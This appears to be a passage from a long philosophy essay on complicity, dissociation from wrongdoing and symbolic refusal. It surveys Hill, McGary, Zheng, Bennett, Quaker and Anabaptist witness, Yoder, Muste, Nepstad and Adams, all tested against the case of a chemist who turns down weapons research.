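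Zheng adds that the outward act must be publicly discernible and oppositional. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is an awkward case for this requirement. He disagreed with what the project had become, and he left, but he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. By Zheng's standard, leaving on those terms did not dissociate him from the bomb, which seems harsh given that he had crossed an ocean to get away from it. It may be better to say that he stopped taking part when he left, and that he openly opposed nuclear weapons only after the war. Zheng uses "disassociation" only when a person does both.

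Some writers also consider how much a person risks or gives up. Zheng reports that for the philosopher Howard McGary (1986), a person dissociates herself more strongly the more risk she accepts, the more firmly she refuses to profit, and the more time and influence she spends. Tracy Isaacs (2011) holds that an employee who wants to clear herself of her employer's wrongs must do something that might lose her the job. In the earlier discussion of refusals that involve sacrifice, the sacrifice mattered as evidence that the refuser meant it. McGary and Isaacs seem to think it matters as more than evidence. But if two technicians both leave and neither's sincerity is in doubt, it is hard to see why the one without rich parents should be further from the wrong because leaving hurt her more.

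### "I am not one of them!"

Hill accepts part of the complaint that protesters merely want to be, or to appear, morally pure. "To proclaim repeatedly, 'I am not one of them!' seems self-righteous and unnecessary", he writes in a passage that Zheng quotes. Someone who has made her position plain doesn't distance herself further from the wrong by repeating it. Linda Radzik makes a related point about victims. If a member of a group that has committed crimes tells one of its victims that he doesn't consider himself part of the group, he probably won't calm her reasonable fears.

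Hill's conditions address some of the remaining concerns. He does not count an empty gesture as dissociation, though it would satisfy a person who only wanted to appear pure. He also expects a person to look for effective opposition before settling for a statement, which she would have no reason to do if she cared only about her own record.

Still, a protester could satisfy every condition and have a self-regarding motive. Suppose two people have each tried everything that might have stopped an injustice, sincerely condemn it, and now make a protest that will change nothing. One is thinking of the victims, while the other is thinking mainly that she could not bear to have been part of the injustice. Hill's conditions don't distinguish between them. His defender might say that wanting not to be party to a wrong is decent, and that it becomes self-righteous only when the person's attention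 shifts from the wrong to their own goodness. (Hill returned to the wish for moral purity in a 1983 essay.) This defense seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't give George's wife a reason why his wish, though decent, should come before their children's needs.

### Blame for what one's group does

Other philosophers used the idea of dissociation for a different purpose. After the Second World War, Hannah Arendt and Karl Jaspers asked whether the German people as a whole were guilty of Nazi crimes, and American philosophers took up similar questions during the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. As Zheng explains, it seemed right to them that white people should share responsibility for white supremacy even if they had committed no racist acts themselves, but it seemed wrong to say this of every white person, when some had devoted their lives to fighting racism.

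McGary argues that a person can be morally liable for an unjust practice of a group he identifies with if he fails to dissociate himself from it. Public denunciation is enough only when the person can do nothing more, and even then he must refuse whatever he stands to gain. Usually he must also take direct action. McGary thinks this standard is achievable because modern mass media and political organizations give people ways to act, and he cites the campaigners against slavery as people who met it. *Whitey's Olympics* (2002), a paper on discrimination in international sport, summarizes a later version of the theory. In that version, members are liable only if they know about the practice or are in a position where they should know. Support that helps the group stay powerful can make them liable, even if it is only verbal or psychological.

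Hill uses the idea of dissociation to ask whether it is worth protesting when protest is useless. McGary instead asks whom we may blame, and he treats dissociation as a way of escaping liability that a person would otherwise have.

According to Zheng, Juha Räikkä (1997) holds that a purely symbolic protest may count as dissociation but doesn't excuse anyone, because only genuine opposition can. Opposition is genuine only if it is reasonably effective. It must not come too late, make things worse, or use a feeble method when a better one is available. Even genuine opposition may not be enough if the opponent does something blameworthy in the process, as when someone flies to a conference to protest against inaction on climate change. Räikkä thinks this happens often, since people wrongly assume that they can always oppose one evil practice without supporting another.

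Whether he is right depends on what the person was to blame for. If her fault is that she failed to do something that might have helped, a gesture can't make up for it. But on that view, a person who could not have helped has no fault to excuse, so symbolic protest is either insufficient or unnecessary. Zheng attributes a similar conclusion to Zimmerman (1985), that perhaps nobody should blame a person for failing to dissociate herself from a practice that she has good reason to think she cannot end. Räikkä himself is stricter, and would blame people even for their part in unjust structures that they cannot avoid.

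None of this refutes Hill, whose claim is about the value of protest. A woman who is not to blame for what her government does can still have a reason to make clear that she opposes it, just as the man whose friends beat up the tramp has a reason to stop dining with them even though the beating was not his fault. Räikkä's objection does matter to anyone who hopes that a symbolic refusal will clear them of blame.

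### Whether failing to dissociate is itself complicity

Bennett comes to the idea of dissociation through a debate about punishment. Some philosophers think that wrongdoers simply deserve to suffer and that nothing deeper explains this. Bennett suspects that many people find this idea compelling because they sense that letting a wrong pass makes them party to it. He cites Kant's claim that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute every murderer left in its prisons, so that blood-guilt would not cling to its members.

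In Bennett's main example, a man called B has few other options and takes a job as a close assistant to a powerful person whom he knows to be a sexual predator. B privately blames his employer, but the job requires him to laugh at the employer's jokes and treat him as a good sort, so he does. B feels tainted, and Bennett thinks he is right to. The victims could justifiably reproach B, because he is going along with what happened to them when he ought to take their side.

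Bennett then argues that desert cannot explain why B is complicit. If it is simply a good thing when wrongdoers get what they deserve, then failing to bring this about does not in itself make someone complicit, just as failing to bring about happiness or knowledge does not. If there is instead a basic duty to give wrongdoers what they deserve, someone who neglects it commits a new wrong of his own, whereas a complicit person shares responsibility for the original one.

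Bennett proposes to start from dissociation instead. A person who does not properly treat a wrong as wrong acquiesces in it and risks complicity, and treating it properly requires some outward response. Bennett calls this response an expressive action, like thanking or mourning. Keeping a suitable distance from a wrongdoer does justice to what the wrongdoer did, just as adequate thanks do justice to a favor. The suitable distance depends on how bad the wrong was, and keeping it does not require the wrongdoer to suffer.

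The comparison with thanks raises a difficulty. If I never thank a friend for a favor, I commit a small fault of my own. Similarly, someone who fails to keep his distance from a wrongdoer would seem to commit a new fault, and Bennett objected to the duty to punish on this ground. His best answer is that a person who does not dissociate himself "remains associated" with the wrong. This is plausible for B, who was already connected to the wrong because he works for the predator and supports him from day to day. When B says nothing, he leaves that connection in place. The answer also means that failing to respond makes someone complicit only if something else has connected him to the wrong. Bennett accepts a limit of this kind, since he thinks it unlikely that a person is complicit in a remote stranger's acts merely because he has failed to blame the stranger.

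*Moral Complicity* (2003), a dissertation at Rice University, defines complicity as conduct by which one person expresses a positive attitude toward another's wrongdoing and so aligns herself with it. Helping can count as expressing such an attitude. B's laughter easily fits this definition. Silence fits it only if it conveys approval, which, as Tanesini's examples showed, depends heavily on the setting. Bennett's account is more demanding, since B would owe a response even if his face showed no reaction.

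*Silence as complicity and action as silence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) explains silent complicity without appealing to expression. In one case, Alice tells her friend Bernadette that she is cheating on her spouse and lying about it, and Bernadette never tells her why that is wrong. In another, Benedict sits on the board of a corporation and knows it is doing serious wrong, but says nothing to the other directors, the regulators or the press. Bernadette and Benedict both seem complicit, although speaking up might have changed nothing and neither intends to help. Accounts based on causal contribution, like Gardner's, or on participatory intention, like Kutz's, don't obviously cover these cases.

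According to *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation. Everyone accepts some of these, such as the duty not to lie. If B fails in such a duty regarding something A does, and what A does is wrong, then B's failure is sufficient to make B complicit in it, and explains why. Bernadette has a duty to speak because Alice raised the matter with her, and Benedict has one because he is a director. The article does not set out in full when people must speak, only that they sometimes must and sometimes need not. In a disputed case, the theory therefore identifies the question, whether the silent person had a duty to speak, but does not settle it.

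Like Hill's view, the article's view does not require that speaking would do any good. But the two differ about people who leave quietly. If Benedict resigned from the board tomorrow for health reasons, he would no longer share in running the corporation, yet he would still have withheld what he owed his colleagues. Suppose instead that he stays on and objects at every meeting, but votes through the accounts and collects his fees. He has contributed to his colleagues' deliberation as well as anyone could, but on McGary's view his fees would still matter.

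### Zheng's objection

Zheng accepts that dissociation bears on whether an individual deserves blame, but she thinks it matters far less for changing unjust institutions and can get in the way. She cites two slogans as evidence. Men who answered women's accounts of harassment with #NotAllMen were pointing out that they were not guilty themselves. She believes some Americans who used #NotMyPresident after the 2016 election were doing something similar, in the spirit of the bumper sticker "DON'T BLAME ME: I'm from Massachusetts".

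Many of the men had done nothing to oppose sexism, so they fail the usual conditions for dissociation. Zheng says that the harm occurs even when men meet those conditions. Once a man replies that he is innocent, the conversation turns to whether he is, which delays discussion of the women's complaint. She proposes that people ask instead about what the philosopher David Miller calls *remedial responsibility*, the responsibility for putting a harm right, which people can have without being to blame for the harm. Zheng thinks that everyone who takes part in an unjust system has it, and that people who have successfully dissociated themselves have it as much as anyone else.

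Her most telling example is from the historian Lily Geismer's study of the suburbs around Boston in the 1960s and after. Residents signed pledges not to discriminate by race when they sold or rented their homes. But their zoning rules allowed only single-family houses on plots of at least an acre, which few Black families could afford. Residents fought proposals for affordable housing because they feared for their property values. They supported a scheme that bused Black children to their schools, but it added only one or two children to each classroom, and when state funding for it fell, they vetoed any expansion that would have cut into their own budgets. Zheng thinks they mistook a problem of land and money for a problem of attitudes, partly because they thought well of themselves.

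Hill's conditions deal with these residents fairly well. They could have opposed segregation effectively by changing the zoning, but they didn't, so their pledges were no substitute. Zheng anticipates this reply and says that such a strict standard would exclude almost everyone, including many of the people the original theorists had in mind. That is a serious problem for McGary, who wants to separate the members of a group we may blame from those we may not. It is less serious for Hill, who could accept that few people have ever dissociated themselves from racial injustice and still think it worth doing.

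Her point about attention, by contrast, applies even to people who meet every condition, but it rests on fairly thin evidence. One man who reposted women's messages reported that nearly all the men who commented were defensive, and in interviews conservative voters expressed resentment at being looked down on by liberals. Zheng does not compare these reactions with what would have happened if nobody had dissociated himself. Her argument is also about public statements. George would divert nobody's attention by quietly taking the job at the paint factory, though people may well end up discussing him if he publishes an open letter about his conscience.

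Another disagreement is about when opposition is hopeless. Suppose ten technicians each know that they can't stop the laboratory's work alone but could if all ten went on strike. Each makes a sincere protest and resigns, and the laboratory hires ten others. Individually, they seem to meet Hill's condition, because none of them had an effective way to oppose the work. Zheng would say that they had one together and wasted it. She recommends that people use the roles they already have and push at their limits, which the ten can no longer do. Whether the technicians meet Hill's condition depends on whether "opportunity" means what a person can do alone or what she could do with others she might persuade. On the broader reading, the condition is close to Zheng's view, and far fewer protests are merely symbolic.

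People are divided on the same issue over the 2003 marches against the Iraq war. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* asks what value the marches had, given that the war went ahead and that the activist Tariq Ali judged ten years later that they had left no lasting legacy. In a reply on the same site, Thau (2023) reads the marchers' slogan, "Not in Our Name", as an acknowledgement that citizens have a special responsibility to try to stop their own government's unjust policies, since they put it in power and are best placed to change its course, rather than as the statement of dissociation it might seem to be. Thau thinks that the marchers should have tried harder, and that any integrity they preserved means nothing beside more than 300,000 deaths.

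If the marchers could have done more, Hill's own condition already rules out settling for a gesture. If they could not, those people would have died whether or not they marched, so the deaths do not count against marching. Thau's comparison has force because of the belief that the war could have been stopped, or at least that people gave up too soon.

### Someone who never joined

These writers all describe people who have some connection to the wrong. Zheng defines dissociation as separating oneself from a practice upheld by a group to which one belongs, and McGary speaks of a group that the person identifies with. George does not belong to the laboratory, so on these definitions he has nothing there to dissociate himself from.

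Bennett similarly writes that B can sensibly think he would be a better person if he had never taken the job, or if he left it after openly expressing his blame. B has to say something only if he leaves. If he had turned the job down, he could have stayed clear of his employer's wrongs without explaining himself to anyone. The technician with ten years at the laboratory also has something to dissociate herself from, and leaving quietly may not be enough, whereas George can simply turn the job down.

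George might have other ties to the research. If the government runs the laboratory, he helps to pay for it through his taxes. Turning down the job doesn't change that, since a baker who pays the same taxes and was never offered the job has the same tie. To dissociate himself as a citizen, George would have to do what the baker would have to do, such as campaign against the research or, like Thoreau, refuse to pay the tax. He also has some connection with the older chemist, who has admitted that he is not too keen on chemical warfare himself. If Bernadette owed Alice an honest word, George may owe the older man one. He would then fall short if he turned down the job but blamed the commute.

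People also admire hopeless resistance by those who could not be dissociating themselves from the wrong. The Jews who rose against the Germans in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943 had almost no hope of saving themselves or the ghetto. They were the victims, and nobody could have thought them responsible. If their revolt was worth making for more than the harm it did to the enemy, the reason must be different from the one Hill gives for protest.

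So if a chemist never joined, saying that he dissociated himself from the work adds little to saying that he isn't doing it. A man who turned the job down because he disliked the commute isn't doing it either. George differs from that man in why he refused, so a defender who thinks George's refusal was more valuable has to find the extra value in George's reasons.

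## Pacifist witness: refusing war without expecting to stop it

Many pacifists have refused to fight in wars they had no hope of preventing. Like George, most had no earlier involvement from which to dissociate themselves. They often call their refusal *testimony* or *witness*, meaning that they act to testify to a truth, whether or not this changes events. The words come from religious communities, chiefly the Quakers and the Anabaptists, and the people who use them usually rely on beliefs about God that George may not hold.

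### What Quakers and Anabaptists mean by witness

In January 1661, George Fox and eleven other Quakers signed *A Declaration from the harmless and innocent people of God, called Quakers* and presented it to King Charles II. The king had mentioned the Quakers in a proclamation about a plot, and the signatories said in the declaration's full title that they wanted to clear themselves of it. They rejected "all outward wars and strife" for any purpose and added, "this is our testimony to the whole world".

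The Quakers who signed the declaration denied plotting, but plotters would have done the same, so they had to give the king some reason to believe them. In a passage reprinted in The Friend's *The Peace Testimony of the Religious Society of Friends*, they argued that the spirit of Christ, which guided them, was "not changeable", so it could not forbid fighting as evil at one time and command it at another. They also claimed that they had always practiced peace, which was less convincing because, as Paul Buckley points out in Friends Journal, many Quakers had served in the English civil wars. Buckley thinks the signatories believed that Quakers could not be violent because they were God's chosen people and the only true Christians, and he does not consider the declaration an antiwar statement.

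The signatories were testifying about themselves, so their conduct could prove them wrong. If Quakers had joined an armed rising the next year, their testimony would have been false, whereas a preacher who says that war is wrong and then enlists may still have spoken the truth. Modern Quakers use "testimony" for the conduct itself. FWCC EMES, their umbrella body for Europe and the Middle East, describes it as "not a form of words, but a mode of life". According to New England Yearly Meeting (2025), early Quakers used the phrase "Truth's Testimony" for the witness that God gives in the human heart. A person who receives this witness then testifies to others by how she lives.

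Someone who refuses to fight as an act of witness has not chosen refusal as the best way to reduce fighting. In its account of the Quaker position, the University of St Andrews' *Peace in Faith and Practice* (2023) quotes the Quaker William Penn, who wrote in 1693 that "a good end cannot sanctify evil means".

The Anabaptists, radicals of the sixteenth-century Reformation whose descendants include the Mennonites and the Amish, reached a similar view by thinking about the crucifixion. They tried to follow Christ by yielding to enemies instead of fighting them. Mast (2015), in *Pacifism as a Way of Knowing*, quotes an early leader, Balthasar Hubmaier, who distinguished three baptisms. A believer receives the first inwardly from the Spirit, the second in water when she declares her faith before the church, and the third in blood, as a martyr or on her deathbed. A martyr therefore completes with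 her body the declaration she began in words. The philosopher Robert Adams (1997) notes in *Symbolic Value* that "martyr" is the Greek word for a witness.

Bayard Rustin, who later organized the 1963 March on Washington, brought the Quaker idea into the American peace movement. The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad describes in *Moral Witness and Political Instrumentality in U.S. Peace Movements* how his Quaker meeting considered providing recreation for soldiers during the Second World War. Rustin objected, writing that war is wrong and that Quakers had a duty to make it impossible "first in us and then in society". As a recognized conscientious objector, he could have done civilian work instead of fighting. But in 1943 he sent his papers back to the draft board, explaining that conscription was as contrary to the teachings of Jesus as war was, and went to prison on a three-year sentence.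 He did not suggest that his absence would hinder the army.

### Yoder on faithfulness and effectiveness

In *Peace Without Eschatology?* (1954), the Mennonite theologian John Howard Yoder tries to explain why nobody should judge such a refusal by its effects. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the last things, such as the return of Christ and the final judgment. Yoder begins by pointing out that people speak of the "peace churches" even though these churches have not made the world peaceful and governments have seldom left their members in peace. He thinks the word "peace" describes what pacifists hope for, and that their conduct makes sense only in light of this hope.

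Yoder believed that two ages, or "aeons", overlap. The old aeon is human history apart from Christ, and in it the state keeps order by force. The new aeon began with Christ and already exists in the church, but it will not replace the old one until the end of history. Borrowing a comparison from the theologian Oscar Cullmann, Yoder compared the time Christians live in to the months between D-Day and the German surrender, when the Allies were fairly sure of winning but the war in Europe went on. Christ refused to defend himself and by any ordinary measure he lost, but God raised him from the dead. His followers should expect to lose too, and leave it to God to turn their losses into victory. Nonresistance, Yoder wrote, is right "not because it works", but because it anticipates that victory.

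So for Yoder, Christians have to obey, and God alone is responsible for the result. Yoder uses this to answer the charge that a person who doesn't resist evil is complicit in it. He quotes the French writer Charles Péguy, who held that an accomplice is worse than a guilty man. If so, Yoder replies, God must be guilty, since he made people free to sin and then let them kill his son. Yoder calls God's attitude patience. But on Yoder's own account God will put everything right in the end, which a bystander at a murder can't do, so the comparison with God excuses her only if she can rely on him to do it.

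Yoder returned to the argument in the last chapter of *The Politics of Jesus* (1972), his best-known book. Harder (2007), in *The Dichotomy Between Faithfulness and Effectiveness*, lists three assumptions that Yoder challenges there. People who try to steer history assume that they can see and manage how causes lead to effects, that they know enough to choose a goal for the whole of society, and that success in moving society toward this goal is a measure of right conduct. Yoder's argument could fail even if he is right about the first two, since a doctor who often can't predict whether a drug will work should still care whether it does.

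Against the third assumption, Yoder appeals to the example of Jesus, who could have sought political power but accepted the cross instead, and so "gave up every handle on history". Yoder concedes that one might call this very effective in the long run, but he denies that Jesus chose it to make sure that things turned out right. In a sentence that Mast quotes, Yoder says that the obedience of God's people is related to the triumph of God's cause as the cross is to the resurrection, not as cause to effect. Being crucified does not make a person rise again, and similarly a refuser can hope that God will make something of her refusal but can't point to any process by which it will help.

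Yoder's case therefore rests on the premise that it is not up to human beings to secure the outcome of history, which means both that they can't secure it and that God will. If only the first part were true, nobody would be answerable for how history ends, but people would still have reason to care about smaller outcomes within their reach, such as whether a neighbor survives the year.

### Responsibility for the victims

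Yoder was arguing mainly against Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian whose "Christian realism" accepted some violence as a necessary evil. Adams describes it as the most influential theory in mid-twentieth-century American Christian ethics. According to Harder, Niebuhr admired pacifism as the vocation of a minority but considered it irresponsible as a principle for all Christians. Yoder sets out the underlying argument with some respect. It holds that a Christian may let an enemy strike him but has a responsibility to protect others from attack, and that sometimes only force will do. On this view, even a war may be better than letting a tyranny spread.

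This objection does not apply to everyone who refuses to fight. Where one soldier more or less makes no difference, a man who refuses to serve leaves nobody less protected. But Yoder wrote that pacifism is "not the prophetic vocation of a few individuals", and that God calls every Christian to it. If every Christian in the Allied countries had refused to fight in 1940, the victims of Nazi Germany would have lost most of their defenders. A pacifist minority does less harm, partly because other people do the fighting.

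Yoder agrees that Christians have a responsibility to society but disputes what it is. He rejects the assumptions that people should love their own family and compatriots more than their enemies and that an attacker's life is worth less than his victim's. He denies that killing the attacker can be an act of Christian love. He also denies that letting evil happen is as blameworthy as committing it, an idea Williams found in the consequentialist's advice to George. Yoder writes that we would be to blame for a war, but not for what a tyrant does. Plenty of people without religious beliefs would agree with him that letting evil happen is not as blameworthy as committing it.

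Yoder adds that human beings are bad at weighing the evil a war would do against the evil it might prevent, and that people use talk of the lesser evil to approve whichever war their country is preparing for. In 1950–51 he heard the Swiss theologian Karl Barth lecture on war. Barth spent most of an hour condemning nearly every cause for which nations fight, and his students became uneasy, especially when he called pacifism "almost infinitely right". Then he allowed that Switzerland might fight in its own defense, and the students relaxed and applauded. Yoder thought they had heard only the exception. One lecture can't show that lesser-evil arguments cause more wars than they prevent, and Yoder is here objecting to their consequences. Nor does the story give the person under attack a reason to accept the pacifist's decision. Yoder's answer to her has to be that the attacker will not win in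 the end, because God will defeat him.

James McClendon, another theologian who defended Christian pacifism, replied to Niebuhr that the new life has already begun. In passages that Adams quotes, McClendon complains that Niebuhr ignores the Holy Spirit's power "to make Christians Christ-like", and so offers a strategy for living sinfully in a sinful world rather than one for a transformed life. McClendon thinks enough of the Kingdom of God has arrived for Christians to live by its rules now, and that a community which does so has "revolutionary possibilities". So a pacifist who belongs to such a community has not simply withdrawn from society.

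Adams thinks the two men differ mainly over how much of what Christians hope for has already happened, a question theologians discuss under the name *realized eschatology*. If God has already changed his followers deeply, a community that renounces violence has a fair chance of living as it means to. If they remain much as they were, it makes more sense to look for God's grace in ordinary politics, with its conflicts and compromises. Adams believes Niebuhr underrated how far people can change, but he leans toward Niebuhr's side because history suggests to him that even the best Christian communities are tempted to pride and sometimes fall into very harmful sins.

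If Adams is right, much of the dispute is about facts. Niebuhr and McClendon could agree that people should do what makes sense in their situation but disagree about fighting because they disagree about what that situation is.

### Yoder's second thoughts about effectiveness

Something similar may be true of Yoder, because he did not give up all concern with results, as evidence collected by Harder shows. In *The Christian Witness to the State* (1964), Yoder wrote that nobody can calculate how obedience leads to success, but that "in the long run the right way is also the most effective". In another essay he said that a church can pioneer schools and social services because, unlike a public agency, it can risk failing. In lectures published in 1983, he told a student that the longer he looked at the question of effectiveness, the less he trusted that way of putting the issue, partly because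 something can be effective in the short term but not in the long term, or the reverse. In a 1994 epilogue to the last chapter of *The Politics of Jesus*, he wrote that to follow Jesus "does not mean renouncing effectiveness", because Jesus gives us a clue to which ways of acting go with "the grain of the cosmos". Harder can't tell whether Yoder had changed his mind or had found a plainer way to say what he had always thought.

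The statements are consistent if Yoder meant that a Christian should not decide what to do by predicting effects, but may trust that what she does will prove effective. She can't use this trust to persuade anyone who doubts it, as Yoder admits when he says that he uses the language of effectiveness to proclaim a "hope which I cannot prove".

A consequentialist who shared the hope would probably be a pacifist too. Yoder would still say she had the wrong reason, since he thinks Christians should obey whether or not they can see any good coming of it. But the two would act the same way, and neither would be giving up anything in the end. In the version of George's case where refusing changes nothing, however, the research goes ahead and no later event makes up for it.

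### Muste's case for saying no

A. J. Muste, an American minister and pacifist, expected more from refusal in the near future. *Of Holy Disobedience* (Muste, 1952) discusses the draft law's option for religious objectors to do civilian work for the nation's "health, safety and interest" instead of joining the army. Muste believed most pacifists favored accepting this option. They argued that God calls people to serve others, so "positive" service was better than the merely negative act of refusing to register. Muste advised young men to refuse.

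Muste replies first that an objector who takes his faith seriously is already doing something worthwhile. A farmer or teacher who brings up a family and treats his neighbors unselfishly is serving God. If he drops this for a relief project as soon as Congress passes a draft law, Muste says, he should ask himself whether he is afraid of what people will think. Muste also denies that the state can know what God wants a Christian to do. If the war department can decide that, he asks, why shouldn't the labor department tell Christians where to work in peacetime?

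Muste's other main point is that compulsion changes the service. During the Second World War, some objectors in the civilian camps said it was hypocritical to talk of spontaneous service there, since the government had taken them "by the scruff of the neck". Muste agrees, and thinks a man can consistently accept the work only if he regards it as an evil the state is inflicting on him and bears it gladly, as Jesus told people to go two miles with anyone who forced them to go one. The Mennonites came closest to this, and Muste believes their young men had a less frustrating time in the camps than most. But he doubts that a pacifist should submit even in this spirit, because complying helps the conscription of boys who have no such choice run smoothly.

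Muste also makes something like the self-protection charge against his opponents, who said that eighteen-year-olds were too immature to face prison. It seemed to him that many pacifist ministers worked harder to keep a young objector out of jail than to make ordinary parishioners think twice about the army, where they would learn to kill and might die. A minister could expect trouble from his congregation for encouraging a boy to defy the draft, but not for helping him adjust to the army. Muste wondered whether these older people, who thought they were sparing the young, were in his words "sparing ourselves". The law offered civilian service only to religious objectors. Others who were equally sincere had to choose between the army and prison, so a religious man who accepted civilian service was benefiting from discrimination.

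Muste calls refusal "the beginning and the core" of any realistic movement against war, and denies that it is an act of despair. He argues that political leaders ignore peace protests because they know nearly all the protesters will go along once war comes, and few would even risk their jobs. Like Havel, he thinks rulers who depend on an appearance of unanimity have reason to fear a single open refusal.

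These are predictions about results, and they depend on how many people refuse. If leaders ignore a million protesters because they expect only a handful to refuse, a handful of refusals gives them no reason to think again. Refusers would have to inspire many others, and Muste admits that few eighteen-year-olds will refuse at first. He has better evidence that refusers can make things easier for later objectors. Objectors in the First World War did not prevent the Second, but according to Muste all competent observers agree that their severe suffering was largely why Britain and the United States made fairly liberal provision for objectors in the later war.

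Muste also observes that leaders say they "have no choice" but to spend more on arms, and that citizens say they have no choice but to conform. He thinks a man who refuses to register shows that at least one person did have a choice, even if nobody else refuses.

### What witness groups have achieved

Nepstad tries to assess witness as a strategy. She distinguishes *political instrumentality*, where a movement uses marches, boycotts and other pressure to change policies, from *moral witness*, where activists use largely symbolic acts to draw attention to a moral issue. Her evidence comes from Rustin's career and from the "Catholic Left", a group of priests, nuns and laypeople who resisted the Vietnam War.

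Rustin combined the two approaches for decades. In December 1959 he and eighteen others set out from Ghana to enter the site in the Algerian desert where France planned to test nuclear weapons. French troops stopped them in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, and the tests went ahead. But the attempt drew wide press coverage, and Nepstad credits it with prompting protests in several places, including a march by tens of thousands in Morocco. Moroccans had their own reasons to object to French bombs in the Sahara, so it is unclear how much Rustin's group contributed.

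The Catholic Left became famous for raiding draft offices. In October 1967 four men poured blood over files in Baltimore, and the following May nine people burned files in nearby Catonsville with homemade napalm, having told the press beforehand. By one estimate there were 53 such raids between 1968 and 1972. In one, in Chicago, fifteen people destroyed about 50,000 files. Nepstad allows that the raids may have saved thousands of men from the war. But she points out that the authorities may have drafted other men instead, in which case the rescued men were as replaceable as George and the raiders changed only who was sent.

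She thinks the raids mattered mainly because they made Catholics argue about the war. She relies on the historian Penelope Adams Moon's study of letters to Catholic newspapers and magazines. One reader was tired of clergymen who broke laws and insulted her country. Another asked how people could be disgusted by blood on files, then read the casualty figures and turn calmly to the comics.

Some of the same activists later tried to provoke a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In September 1980 eight of them entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on the nose cones of missiles and poured blood on the equipment. They received sentences of eighteen months to ten years. Their example started the Plowshares movement, which carried out nearly a hundred such actions over the following decades, but the Catholic press took less and less notice. Many members liked to quote the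 monk Thomas Merton's advice to a young activist, "Do not depend on the hope of results." Nepstad thinks this attitude contributed to the decline, because the activists cared about being faithful and so had no incentive to try new tactics, and they cut themselves off from peace groups they considered too timid.

Rustin went to the other extreme. From 1965 he said little about Vietnam, because he needed President Johnson's support for a plan to spend $100 billion over ten years on jobs and incomes. Other pacifists felt that he had betrayed them, and one accused him of "apostasy". He lost their support, Johnson left office, and the plan failed. Nepstad concludes that movements do best when they use both witness and political pressure.

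That may be good advice, but two cases cannot establish it. Rustin's plan might have failed anyway, given the cost of the war. Moon offers other explanations for the silence about Plowshares. Bishops had closed or taken over many liberal Catholic papers, and they had already condemned nuclear weapons, which made such protests less shocking. Many Catholics also believed the missiles protected them from the Soviet Union, a worry that had not arisen over Vietnam. A follower of Merton would not accept that a shrinking audience made the movement a failure, since he never thought the audience was the point. Nepstad describes such activists as largely concerned with self-fulfillment, but her evidence shows only that they cared more about obeying God than about changing policy, and obeying God can require great personal sacrifice.

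### Yoder's own conduct

If a person's life is her testimony, her conduct is evidence for or against what she testifies to, and Yoder sexually abused many women. Webb's *John Howard Yoder and the Violent Power of Pacifism*, a column hostile to pacifism, summarizes Mark Oppenheimer's *New York Times* report on the abuse. In an unpublished 1975 essay, Yoder argued that "nongenital affective relationships" could help men to heal women. Shortly before his death in 1997, he admitted to groping and other aggressive conduct but denied having intercourse with the women. The Mennonite Church later formed a group to help the women recover.

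Webb accepts that one man's conduct does not invalidate pacifism. Yoder's arguments about the two aeons are no weaker now that his conduct is known. But McClendon's answer to Niebuhr depends on Christians actually becoming different, and only their lives can show whether they do. Yoder, one of the most admired pacifist thinkers of his century, abused women while he was writing about suffering love. His case fits Adams's remark about the sins of the best communities better than it fits McClendon's hopes.

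The abuse also makes it harder to accept Yoder's teaching that followers of Jesus do not have to defend themselves. Mast, who develops Yoder's ideas, admits that people can easily mistake this teaching for acceptance of abuse, and reports that feminist scholars have asked whether anyone should urge self-emptying on people whose full humanity others have taken by force. He answers that yielding, properly understood, is a free act of giving what someone else was trying to take. Rustin's refusal was free in this sense. A woman whose revered teacher tells her that his advances will heal her is not in a good position to refuse, and if she gives in, her yielding is not an act of witness.

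### Without the theology

Someone who does not believe in God can't rely on God's eventual victory, or on God as an audience for his refusal. When George's letter goes into the bin unread, nobody at the laboratory learns what he meant by it, but a Quaker in his place would think that God knew. Without that belief, a refuser has to accept that some refusals reach nobody and that some losses are final.

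The pacifist can keep Yoder's doubts about steering history. Adams, who is not a pacifist, calls utilitarianism "an ethics for people who think they can plan the future". Adams argues that it is useful only to someone who can estimate the likely results of each option fairly reliably and has a significant chance of improving them. A conscript often can't do either. But if he can't tell what difference he will make, that gives him no more reason to refuse than to serve. The doubts don't help George either, because the altered case stipulates that the results are the same whatever he does.

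Penn's rule against doing evil that good may come of it and Yoder's distinction between committing a wrong and letting it happen also hold without God. If working on the weapons is wrong, both give George a reason not to do it. But a man who turns down the job without thinking of testimony has the same reason, so the rule and the distinction don't explain what witness adds.

McClendon's idea of living now by the rules of a better world has a secular counterpart. Adams compares it to Rawls's theory of justice, which Rawls works out for a society whose members generally comply with just principles. A chemist might behave as all chemists would in a decent world. This makes sense for a believer, because he expects such a world to come. Yoder wrote that when God sends the new Jerusalem, Christians should be people who "will not feel strange there". A chemist who doesn't expect such a world would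 be preparing for something that may never happen, and Niebuhr would tell him to deal with the other chemists as they are.

That leaves Muste's thought that a refuser shows refusing was possible. If George turns down the salary, it is a fact that a man with a family to support did so, even if nobody ever hears of it. His wife could accept this and still ask why it should matter to her. Muste could have told her that God cared about it. Without appealing to God, George has to explain why it is worth so much to stand against something he cannot stop.

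## Robert Adams on symbolic acts and being for the good

Robert Adams leaned toward Niebuhr in the dispute about pacifism, but he thinks a person can have a good reason to stand against an evil he can't stop, and that this reason doesn't depend on God. He argues for this in *Symbolic Value* (1997), an essay he later incorporated into his book *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999).

### A salute in a café

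Adams begins with a puzzle about martyrs. He defines a martyr as someone who testifies to a belief and suffers a substantial loss, though not necessarily death, because other people oppose her cause. A man who spends his fortune on a monument to a hero whom everybody admires has given up a great deal for what he believes, but he is not a martyr, since nobody opposes him. The early Church told Christians not to deny their faith or offer a pagan sacrifice under any threat, whether or not holding out would do any good. It isn't obvious what harm a Christian would have done by making the sacrifice and keeping her faith in her heart.

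One answer is that God forbids it. Adams finds it hard to stop at this answer, because anyone will want to know why God would ask for a martyrdom that did no good. If there could be no good reason for the command, it is harder to believe that God gave it.

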